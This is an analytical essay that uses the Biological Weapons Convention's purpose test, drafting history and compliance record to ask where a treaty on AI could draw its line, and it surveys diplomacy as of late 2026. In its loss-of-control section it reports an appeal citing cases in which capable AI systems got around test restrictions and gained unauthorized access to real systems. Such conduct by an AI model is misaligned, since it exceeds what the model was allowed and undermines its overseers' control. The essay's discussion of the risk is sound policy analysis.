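# An AI Treaty Modelled on the Biological Weapons Convention: Separating Prohibited from Permitted AI Development

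## What a treaty on AI would have to define

A treaty limiting artificial intelligence (AI) would be an agreement among states about which AI systems their laboratories, companies and armed forces may build and use. One possible model is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972. Its drafters faced a similar problem, because the microbes, equipment and skills used to make biological weapons are also used to make vaccines. Governments wanted to ban the weapons without stopping vaccine production, so the drafters prohibited work based on its purpose. It is unclear whether this approach would work for AI, partly because a hospital and an army can use the same AI model, and partly because many people who want a treaty fear systems that nobody intended as weapons.

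### Arms control treaties and dual use

The core of an arms control treaty is what each state promises never to do, or to do only within limits. These promises bind only the parties, meaning the states that have ratified or acceded to the treaty. Companies and scientists are not parties, so treaties commonly require each state to pass laws that govern them, as Article IV of the BWC does. An AI treaty would rely heavily on such laws, since private companies build most of the leading models.

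Parties also want to verify that the others are keeping their word. Verification ranges from inspectors who count and seal material on site to forms that governments fill in about themselves. The BWC is near the self-reporting end. Its parties agreed in 1986 to report every year on matters such as high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes and vaccine plants, according to the *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). A party that suspects a breach can consult the other side or ask the Security Council to investigate, according to a conference paper by the United Nations (2025). Roughly every five years, the parties hold a review conference, where they agree on how to read old wording in light of new science. The next one is in 2027, according to a UN brochure, *Biological Weapons Convention*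 (2022).

The BWC opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. UNODA counts 189 parties; Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed without ratifying, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither. Every party gives up biological weapons completely and in return keeps the right to pursue and share biology for peaceful purposes.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968, entered into force in 1970 and has about 190 parties. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they keep access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Parties can leave the treaty. *Nucléaire en Iran* (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the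 Supreme Leader, asked the authorities to study withdrawal. Iran was still a party at the time of the report.

Both treaties deal with dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. A fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or anthrax, and a centrifuge can enrich uranium for a reactor or, with more passes, for a bomb. AI is also dual-use. A model that finds flaws in software can help an engineer repair them or an intruder exploit them, and the two may type nearly the same request.

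### The AI terms

A current AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer's computers run the model on enormous quantities of data and adjust the weights step by step to reduce its errors. Inference is running the trained model to answer a question or perform a task. The distinction matters for drafting because limits on development mostly restrict training, while limits on military use restrict inference, which can happen years later in another country. Weights are stored as files, and anyone who obtains a copy can run the model, or train it further, with far less hardware than the original training required.

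Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For language models a standard estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Where a model activates only some of its weights for each token, N counts only those. With 500 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens, the estimate comes to 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

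A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The models that qualify change as new ones are released, so a treaty that used the term without a date or a numerical threshold would forbid something different each year.

"Superintelligence" is harder to define because it is used in two senses. In the technical literature it means AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general. In September 2026 the White House said that the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to the term, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). When Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving", Common Dreams had to explain in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* that he did not mean it in the president's sense.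 A treaty banning superintelligence would cover every chatbot on sale if it used the White House's definition, but might cover nothing that yet exists if it used the technical one.

### Weapon use and loss of control

People who ask for a treaty on AI may have either of two dangers in mind, and the dangers call for different prohibitions.

The more familiar danger is the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. A state or an armed group might use AI to break into a power grid, help design a pathogen or choose targets. António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, warned in November 2026 that the capacity to weaponize AI lies with two countries and a limited number of companies, as dpa-AFX reported in *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. In these cases somebody has a hostile aim, and a rule can apply to that aim or to the act, while the model may remain legal for other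 users. A purpose test takes this approach, forbidding an item or activity unless a peaceful purpose justifies it. Lawyers call this test the general purpose criterion, and it is central to the BWC.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its developers did not want and people cannot stop or correct it. This can happen without any hostile aim. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), an appeal that Norway and Finland launched in September, points to recent cases in which capable systems got around the restrictions of their tests and gained unauthorized access to real systems. These incidents fall well short of a permanent loss of control, but they happened without anyone having to order an attack. The leaders of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, went further on 30 November, writing that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it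 far exceeded human understanding, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

A purpose test does little against an AI system that is dangerous even when its developer means no harm, because a sincere peaceful purpose doesn't make the system safer. An object ban, which forbids a thing whatever its owner intends, could help, as could a limit on building it. But an object ban also stops harmless and useful work on the forbidden thing.

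A ban on AI weapons and a ban meant to prevent loss of control also create different incentives. A state that secretly breaks a weapons ban may gain an advantage, so each party has reason to suspect the others. Loss of control would harm the state responsible along with everyone else, which should make compliance easier, but only if governments believe that control would fail. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, rejects a halt because he believes that developers can build AI safely and that authoritarian states must not get there first, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A government that reasons this way would have the same grounds for suspecting its rivals under either ban.

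### Four candidate dividing lines

A treaty could follow the BWC in defining prohibited work by its purpose, banning only AI development that has no peaceful justification and permitting the rest. This approach addresses weapon use, and it requires outsiders to judge intentions.

A training compute threshold avoids that judgement. States would forbid or license training above a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), regardless of who did it or why. Large training runs need many specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which inspectors can look for. But compute is only a proxy for danger, since better methods can produce a dangerous model with fewer operations.

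A third possibility is for a treaty to prohibit particular fields of research, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own more capable successors. Such a ban would be difficult because some of this research needs only a few people and modest equipment.

Finally, a treaty could regulate military use of AI but not its development. Armed forces might promise, for example, never to let an AI system launch an attack without a human decision. That promise would not restrict what civilian laboratories build, so it would do little about loss of control outside the armed forces.

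A treaty aimed at both dangers would probably have to combine these lines. Many current proposals instead use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which new duties begin. These are closer to the real concern than a count of operations, but a developer can measure a model's abilities only after at least some of the training has taken place. A treaty meant to stop a dangerous model before it existed would still need a proxy that officials could check in advance, and training compute is the obvious one.

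### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No government has publicly tabled treaty text that would limit AI development. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and leaves out national defence and most research on systems not yet in use. Draft text for a limit on development has come from outside government, for example from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in California.

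Governments have so far issued appeals. Norway and Finland have called on UN member states to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The call does not yet justify that comparison, because it is not binding and names no thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it at launch, as the Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). By November, 32 states and the European Commission backed it, according to the UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, cited in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI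 Safety Summit in Barbados*.

On 23 November Guterres closed a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, by urging states to agree on a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year. Gill had already said that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. The Berliner Zeitung reported in *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* that the closing declaration is a political appeal and that there is no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The organisers kept military uses off the agenda.

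The United States and China claim some progress on military use. After the two presidents met in Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Public reporting to the end of November shows no separate session of the dialogue, so the Shenzhen summit of 19 November may have been the promised exchange.

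The main source for what the presidents agreed there is Bessent's television interview the next day, which AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement in two ways: humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first is much broader, covering a drone's choice of target and perhaps a program that routes fuel trucks, both of which the second could leave to the machine. The Chinese account is even vaguer: Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the Xinhua report that Rediff quoted in *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither account quotes an agreed text.

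Agreement on limiting development would be harder to reach. At the same summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Three days earlier, his Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centres. Washington is therefore already trying to limit a rival's compute, but through export controls that place no matching limit on itself. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

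Much of the pressure to slow AI development comes from AI companies. In September, executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for a slowdown, while the heads of Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia wanted to continue, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. That month, Trump brought leading executives together to sign a White House accord that rests mainly on self-regulation. Two months later, Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for more than self-regulation.

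On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their protections were adequate before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The company suggested comparing models by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A value of 10 means that the prediction is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September and, as A News reported, it cited the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. A state that stopped alone would also lose ground to others.

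Amodei published an outline for legislation the same day. The outline includes risk assessments before training, government power to block models that fail independent tests, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to build its successor. He added that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Some AI safety experts told Common Dreams that his plan would not stop the most dangerous advances, and Representative Greg Casar responded to the plan by promoting the bill he wrote with Senator Bernie Sanders to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI.

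In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel has proposed a similar bill. More than 70 members of both houses asked Andy Burnham to support it, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). As national laws, the two bills could restrain developers within each country's reach but would not oblige other governments to do the same.

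## How the Biological Weapons Convention defines what is forbidden

The main prohibition in the BWC is a single sentence in Article I. Each party undertakes "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" what its two clauses describe. The agents clause covers biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other ...". A biological agent is typically a microbe that causes disease, and a toxin is a poison of a kind produced by living things, such as ricin, but the treaty does not list specific agents or toxins. The weapons clause covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use those agents or toxins "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

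Negotiators in Geneva wrote the definition between 1968 and 1971, working from British and Soviet drafts. Jozef Goldblat's *CB Disarmament Negotiations, 1920-1970* (1971), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), recorded the arguments as they happened. Britain wanted a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union and its allies insisted that the same treaty ban chemical weapons, until in March 1971 they suddenly gave way and submitted their own draft on biological weapons. According to UNODA, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical texts on 5 August. That November, the British minister Joseph Godber told Parliament that the result covered much the same ground as Britain's 1969 draft, although it stemmed directly from the Soviet one (Hansard, 1971).

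| Text | Forbidden acts | Test for agents | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| British working paper, August 1968 | produce | "no independent peaceful justification" (one of three options) | banned if aimed at forbidden production |
| British draft, July 1969 | produce, otherwise acquire | "no independent peaceful justification" | banned if aimed at forbidden production |
| British draft, August 1970 | produce, otherwise acquire | "no justification for prophylactic or other peaceful purposes" | banned if aimed at forbidden production |
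| Soviet-bloc draft, April 1971 | develop, produce, stockpile, otherwise acquire | "not designed for the prevention of disease or for other peaceful purposes" | not mentioned |
| Article I as signed, 1972 | develop, produce, stockpile, otherwise acquire, retain | no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" | not mentioned |

Roughly speaking, the verbs in Article I are Soviet and the test for agents is British.

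### The forbidden acts

"Develop" covers the work, before any production, of turning an organism or a device into something a military could use. "Otherwise acquire" covers purchase, theft and gifts. "Retain" appears in neither the British drafts nor the Soviet-bloc draft of April 1971, and it closes a gap, because the justification for holding a stock can lapse. A government might obtain a culture for a vaccine programme, shut the programme down and keep the culture. Without "retain", it could answer that it had acquired the stock lawfully. Article II gave parties nine months to destroy stocks that already existed when the treaty took effect or divert them to peaceful use, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) notes in its summary of the treaty.

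The words "never in any circumstances" deal with retaliation. Many states that joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, reserved a right to use them against violators. The United Arab Republic (now Egypt) proposed adding the phrase to the Soviet-bloc draft so that no state could attach a similar reservation to the new treaty. In *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, a legal note for the United Nations, Tuzmukhamedov reads the phrase as giving up reciprocity altogether, which means that a party attacked with anthrax may not make anthrax weapons in reply.

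Article I does not mention the use of biological weapons, which is odd for a weapons treaty. The British drafts banned use, but the Soviet bloc argued that the Geneva Protocol already covered it, and that a new ban on using only biological weapons would detract from the Protocol, which also covered chemical ones. Sweden, India, Brazil and several other states agreed. The 1996 review conference declared that use nevertheless violates the convention, and later conferences repeated this. That reading is sensible, since a state can hardly use a weapon that it has never developed, acquired or retained.

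### Agents and weapons

The agents clause is a purpose test. It forbids no organism as such, so a party may hold smallpox virus or plague bacteria if it has a peaceful reason for holding that organism in that amount. The weapons clause comes close to an object ban. It mentions no quantities and makes no exception for peaceful or protective purposes, so it forbids even a single bomb designed to spread plague. On the plain wording, a government could not defend the bomb by saying it wanted to test gas masks against it, although later disputes over biodefence centred on arguments of that kind.

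An early Soviet-bloc draft showed why both clauses were needed. The 1969 version, which covered chemical and biological arms together, prohibited "weapons" but not the agents inside them. Britain and the United States objected that a state could then stockpile agents as long as it never loaded them into munitions. The sponsors later extended their draft to cover equipment specially designed for using the weapons. Mongolia, one of those sponsors, argued that without such equipment the agents tended to become a burden and were dangerous to store.

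The weapons clause still depends on purpose, because somebody has to decide what an object was designed for. This is easy for a shell with a compartment for bacteria but harder for a crop sprayer, since a farmer and an attacker could use the same machine. SIPRI noticed the problem in the 1970 wording, which left unclear the status of installations that were not designed for warfare but could be used for it with little or no adaptation. In practice the weapons clause does not restrict ordinary fermenters and sprayers, and the treaty relies mostly on the agents clause.

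### Why the drafters chose purpose

Britain's working paper of August 1968 offered three ways to ban biological weapons without stopping medical and veterinary work. A treaty could ban producing agents on a scale that had no independent peaceful justification, for hostile purposes, or in quantities incompatible with a promise never to wage biological warfare. Britain's draft treaty of July 1969, reprinted in CBW Events' *July 2019 selections*, adopted the first option and applied it to the type of agent as well as the scale of production.

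Other delegations proposed lists and numerical limits, mostly with chemicals in mind. In March 1971, Sweden suggested that the strictest controls should apply to chemicals lethal at less than a milligram per kilogram of body weight, to toxins, and to biological agents with no recognised peaceful use. States would report any exceptions, and production above about a kilogram might lead to an inspection. The Netherlands worked out a chemical formula for compounds likely to act as nerve gases. No comparable formula was available for microbes. Lethality would have been a poor guide because vaccine laboratories also need dangerous strains, and limits on quantity would have been less useful because microbes multiply. Britain had already warned that anyone could grow these organisms quickly, cheaply and in makeshift facilities.

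The negotiators then argued over what counted as an acceptable purpose. The Dutch disliked "independent" because it was confusing and "peaceful" because governments might interpret it differently. They proposed to permit only what a state required for "prophylactic or protective purposes", meaning roughly the prevention of disease and defence against attack. Britain dropped "independent" in its August 1970 revision, as CBW Events shows, but kept "peaceful" because the Dutch wording would have excluded other legitimate uses. The signed treaty includes "prophylactic", "protective" and "peaceful". Tuzmukhamedov takes the first two to cover vaccines, antidotes, protective clothing and air filtration, and points out that the treaty never defines the other peaceful purposes.

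A smaller difference in wording probably matters more. The test in the Soviet-bloc draft was whether the agents were "designed for" peaceful purposes, while the test in the British drafts was whether they had a "justification", the word Article I uses. Design depends on what the holder intended, whereas a justification is something the holder must be able to produce and others can check against the facts, such as how much vaccine a plant makes and how much culture that takes.

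Under Britain's plan for handling complaints, investigators would have established what types and quantities of biological agents a state was producing and reported the justification the state offered. The Security Council and the other parties would then have decided whether that justification was adequate. The accuser would not have had to find evidence that the state planned to use the agents in war. The final treaty requires states to justify their stocks, but it set up no standing body of investigators to ask for the justification.

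Bijl, Cürük and Ding, in *The INTENT Framework*, a paper for NTI, call the BWC's definition "intent-based" and see the difficulty of proving malicious intent as the treaty's critical weakness. This slightly overstates the legal problem, since an accuser only has to show that no peaceful justification fits. But a state that wants to cheat will offer a plausible justification, and disproving it may require evidence of motive. They propose scoring laboratories on technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency, and sorting them into four tiers, the worst of which could trigger an investigation. The scores might help inspectors decide where to look, but they would not show a breach of Article I, because a careless laboratory can still have a peaceful justification for everything it holds.

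### The same pathogen in two quantities

Suppose a company makes a vaccine against a dangerous bacterium and keeps a few vials of the live organism. The company needs the organism to check that its vaccine works, so it has a peaceful justification for keeping that type of organism. A few vials are a normal amount for such tests, so the quantity is justified too. The country where the company operates is therefore complying with Article I.

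Now suppose that the company has several large tanks of the same strain. The organism is no more dangerous, and the company can still justify holding some of it, but the stock is lawful only if the company can justify this much. If its vaccine consists of killed bacteria and it has orders for tens of millions of doses, it may need every tank, in which case the stock is as lawful as the vials. If it makes the vaccine from a harmless fragment of the bacterium, and can name no product, trial or customer that requires the live organism in bulk, the stock is prohibited, even if nobody finds a bomb or a written order for one.

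If the government was behind the stock, it has breached Article I directly. If the company acted alone, the government's duty comes from Article IV, which covers its own territory and anywhere else under its control.

Article I sets no numerical limit on lawful stocks. A limit would have been easier to enforce, but one low enough to hinder an attacker might have closed vaccine plants, and a state intending to cheat could have stayed just below it and grown the rest in wartime. Without a limit, two governments can look at the same tank and disagree in good faith about whether the stock is lawful. SIPRI expected marginal infringements, and allegations of them, for this reason, and thought that less secrecy around biological research would reduce the risk.

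### Research and development

The British texts covered research from the beginning. The 1968 working paper proposed a ban on research aimed at the forbidden production of agents or equipment. It would also have given civilian medical or health authorities access to any research that might give rise to allegations, and opened that research to international investigation if required. The July 1969 draft turned the ban into a treaty obligation not to "conduct, assist or permit" such research, but dropped the access provisions. The August 1970 revision kept the obligation.

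The Soviet-bloc draft of 1971 left out the British clause on research. Britain said it regretted the omission but co-sponsored the agreed text, which also lacked the clause. SIPRI gives no reason for the change. Negotiators may have agreed with Sweden, which had concluded in 1970 that research on both chemical and biological agents would have to be exempt from prohibition and from compulsory verification. Another possibility is that the clause was lost because negotiators worked from the Soviet bloc's text. Its list of prohibited activities dated from a 1969 draft that never mentioned research, and "develop" was added once that text became the basis for negotiation. SIPRI's account doesn't suggest that anyone fought hard to restore the clause.

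The treaty defines neither research nor development, so it does not fix the boundary between them. Sweden's analysis helps somewhat. Sweden counted work on warfare agents and on devices for spreading them as development, including the preparation of instructions and manuals, and thought that states could ban all of this, along with training, unconditionally. On that view, a study of why one strain infects the lungs more readily than another is research, even if it would interest a weapons designer, while choosing a strain because it would survive release from a missile and writing the handling manual are development. Some work falls between the two, and an honest scientist and a weapons programme might do it in the same way for a long time.

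Article I does not mention research, but it still restricts laboratory experiments, because a laboratory has to hold the organism it experiments on, and Article I covers holding it. If the only reason for the experiment is to make a weapon, the sample has no peaceful justification, and the state is in breach even if the work is called research. Article I mainly does not cover work that involves no agent or equipment, such as calculation, theory and the study of published results. This was perhaps a minor exception for biology in 1971, but it would be a much larger one for AI, where research consists mostly of calculation.

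Defensive research is a further difficulty, because a state that wants to protect its troops has reason to understand the weapons they might face. Britain stressed that its draft would allow passive defence against biological attack, but SIPRI observed that it did not make clear whether this included developing new warfare agents. The final text did not settle the question, and the addition of the word "protective" gave such programmes a stronger basis in the treaty.

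### A state's own territory

The weapons clause refers to "hostile purposes". In the late 1990s, some negotiators in the Ad Hoc Group, which the parties had set up to draft a verification protocol, proposed a definition of the term. It covered a state's use of biological weapons to cause harm in another state with which it was not in military conflict, but not a government's use of them against its own population. The text was in square brackets, which in treaty drafting mark wording that the negotiators have not agreed on.

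Meselson (1999), in *The Meaning of "Hostile Purposes" in the BWC*, called the proposal misguided. He gave the example of a state that produces a toxin to kill or coerce the people of a village on its own territory. This purpose is not prophylactic, protective or peaceful, so producing the toxin violates the agents clause. By the same logic, he argued, a device for delivering the toxin must violate the weapons clause. He also cited the preamble, in which the parties declare that they want to "exclude completely" the use of biological agents and toxins as weapons.

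The step from the toxin to the device is more disputable, since the word "hostile" appears only in the weapons clause and one could try to read it more narrowly. But a narrower reading would have the absurd result that a government could legally build a sprayer but not fill it with the toxin. Tuzmukhamedov also reads the clause broadly, as covering civil wars and internal disturbances that fall short of armed conflict. The bracketed definition never took effect because negotiations on the protocol collapsed in 2001, and Meselson's reading is much better.

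### New organisms and new techniques

A purpose test needs no updating when someone discovers or builds a new organism. The agents clause applies to toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", wording that met a Swedish request for the treaty to cover synthetic toxins as well as natural ones. An engineered virus that did not exist in 1972 is still a biological agent, so its holder needs a justification for it.

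The treaty's review conferences have repeatedly confirmed that Article I covers scientific advances. In 1980 the parties said that it had proved comprehensive enough to cover recent developments. In 1986, with genetic engineering well established, they affirmed that it applied to both natural and artificially created agents, and in 2006 they extended the statement to all developments in the life sciences and other relevant fields. These declarations carry legal weight as evidence of how the parties jointly understand the treaty's wording, but they do not amend it. Amendments have a separate procedure, which no party has ever used.

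Bijl and colleagues draw the same conclusion for gene drives (genetic changes that spread through a wild population), gene editing and pathogens designed with AI. All of these produce a biological agent, and Article I regulates the agent. But the software that designed the pathogen is not itself an agent. A general-purpose program would also be hard to fit into the weapons clause, because nobody designed it to deliver biological agents.

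Open wording also leaves room for argument about what counts as an agent. Cuba accused the United States of spreading *Thrips palmi*, a crop-damaging insect, from an aircraft in 1996. When the BWC parties discussed the accusation, Denmark and the Netherlands said that the convention did not cover insects, according to Bijl and colleagues. The drafting history weakly suggests that it does. Britain's 1969 draft referred to agents that cause death or disease "by infection or infestation", and "infestation" would include insects. The United States had the phrase removed in 1970, but its aim was to emphasize the agents themselves rather than how a disease enters its victim. A list of agents would have settled whether *Thrips palmi* was covered, but it would have missed any agent not on it.

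### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997, defines chemical weapons in Article II as toxic chemicals and their precursors, unless the holder intends them for purposes the treaty allows and their types and quantities fit those purposes. The CWC borrows this test from the BWC but is more specific about the permitted purposes. They include industry, agriculture, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons, as well as military uses that don't depend on a chemical's toxicity, such as rocket fuel.

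The Chemical Weapons Convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including domestic riot control, so police may use tear gas even though the treaty bans it as a method of warfare. In 1968, Britain cited riot control as one reason to deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The BWC has no exemption for law enforcement or riot control.

The CWC supplements the purpose test with three schedules, or lists, of named chemicals and families of chemicals. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no use outside weapons, including nerve agents such as sarin. A party may hold no more than a tonne of these in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial uses. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was a weapon in the First World War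 and is now used to make plastics. Governments must declare any plant that produces more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons check governments' declarations.

Sweden had outlined a similar division in 1970, with an unconditional ban on agents that have a single purpose and compulsory reporting for those that civilian industry needs. Chemical negotiators wanted numerical thresholds because that industry is so large. The United States calculated in 1971 that one per cent of its annual production of elemental phosphorus would be enough for 10,000 tons of nerve agent. Nobody could ask for a justification of every drum, so inspectors use the schedules to determine which factories to visit.

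A poison is a chemical weapon if someone holds it in order to kill, even if it appears on none of the schedules. The nerve agents known as Novichoks were not listed when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, but the attack was still illegal. The parties added Novichoks to Schedule 1 the following year, with effect from June 2020. The listing required governments to declare any they held and made Novichoks subject to the one-tonne ceiling.

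## How the biological ban has worked in practice

The largest known violation of the BWC was already under way when the treaty took effect. The Soviet Union, which had signed in 1972, was enlarging the weapons programme it had promised to end. It was also one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official records, along with the United States and Britain.

### The Soviet programme

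In the early 1970s, Soviet leaders created Biopreparat, an agency that appeared to run civilian institutes for vaccines and medicines. Some of its institutes did make these products, but others developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons for the armed forces, which kept their own laboratories. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the agency who moved to the United States in 1992, estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height in the late 1980s. The figure is rough because Russia has not opened the military's records, so historians depend heavily on what Alibek and other insiders remember.

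One Biopreparat plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, shared its site with a civilian factory. According to Alibek, it could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year if war threatened, though much of this capacity stood idle in peacetime. Article I's purpose test is hard to apply to idle capacity because it requires a state to justify the agents it holds, and an idle plant holds few. The weapons clause adds little, since it covers equipment designed to use an agent but does not mention equipment designed to grow one. The Soviet Union was still in breach, because its scientists developed agents for war and made enough of them to test. But an inspector who visited while the plant was idle might have seen no sign of this except more fermenters than a factory of that kind needed.

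Western governments got their first strong evidence of a Soviet violation from an accident. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and repeated that explanation when the United States asked about the outbreak in March 1980, during the BWC's first review conference. The treaty gave no one the right to visit the city. The United States could have complained to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

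Even a confirmed leak would not have settled whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, since a defensive laboratory may hold anthrax too. Scientists outside government were also unsure whether meat had caused the outbreak. Meselson, who later wrote the analysis of "hostile purposes", at first found the Soviet account plausible. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, said that the military had been responsible, and Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk. The team worked out where the victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Animals had died further along the same line. The team published its results in 1994, fifteen years after the leak. The Soviet Union, which had broken the treaty, had dissolved by then.

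Most other information about the Soviet programme came from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989 and revealed that the agency was developing biological weapons. The British and American governments protested to Mikhail Gorbachev in private instead of using the treaty's procedures. In 1992 Britain, the United States and Russia agreed to visit one another's biological sites, but the arrangement broke down in the mid-1990s before Russia had opened its military laboratories. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* states that Russia and North Korea have active offensive programmes today. Russia denies having one, and no outside body has the power to verify this.

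Alibek also recalled that he and his colleagues assumed the United States was running its own secret programme. No evidence of one has emerged, but the treaty gave the Soviet side no way to check.

### Iraq

Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, so it was not a party while it made biological weapons. The case is useful mainly because inspectors there had authority that the BWC gives to no one. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it to give up its biological weapons and sent a commission, UNSCOM, to make sure it did.

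Iraq at first admitted only to some military research. The inspectors compared its imports with its civilian needs. Around 1988 Iraq had bought some 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, and Iraqi officials could not account for about 17 tonnes of what it had bought. In July 1995 Iraq conceded that it had produced agents in bulk. It had passed off its main production plant, Al Hakam, as an animal feed factory. The next month Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents.

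This is roughly how Britain had wanted the purpose test to work. The inspectors asked Iraq for a justification, checked it against the records and found that it didn't fit. They did not have to prove what Iraq meant to do with the bacteria. But they needed four years and powers that a country is unlikely to accept unless it has been defeated.

Suspicions can also be wrong when there is no inspection to check them. In February 2003 the United States told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile germ factories. After the invasion, American investigators found neither the factories nor any stocks of biological weapons.

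### The American projects disclosed in 2001

The Soviet and Iraqi programmes were plainly offensive, and the only difficulty was proving it. Defensive research is harder to judge, because governments may disagree about whether it is legal even when they know all the facts.

On 4 September 2001, *The New York Times* reported on three secret American projects. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had built and tested a model of a Soviet-designed bomblet for spreading germs, because it feared that someone was selling the design abroad. A Pentagon agency had built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment, to learn whether terrorists could do so unnoticed, and had used it to grow harmless bacteria. Another Pentagon agency planned to recreate a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to check whether the vaccine given to American troops worked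 against it.

The White House said that all of this was defensive and consistent with the treaty. According to the newspaper, however, government lawyers under President Clinton had privately disagreed about the bomblet. Some held that the BWC forbids building such a device for any reason, while the CIA argued that a defensive aim made it lawful.

The anthrax project is the easiest to defend. It fell under the agents clause, which allows "protective" purposes, and testing a vaccine is clearly protective, provided that the laboratory makes no more of the agent than the test requires. Critics could reply that the United States would be creating a dangerous strain it did not yet have, and that every other government could claim the same right. The Nevada factory, by contrast, made no dangerous agent.

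The bomblet fell under the weapons clause, which makes no exception for protective purposes, so its defenders had to rely on the words "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes". They could argue that a copy built for measurement is not designed for hostile purposes, and intelligence officials added that the model lacked a fuse and other parts of a working bomb. The opposing view is that design is a property of the device, so a bomblet shaped to spread bacteria over people is designed for hostile purposes whoever builds it.

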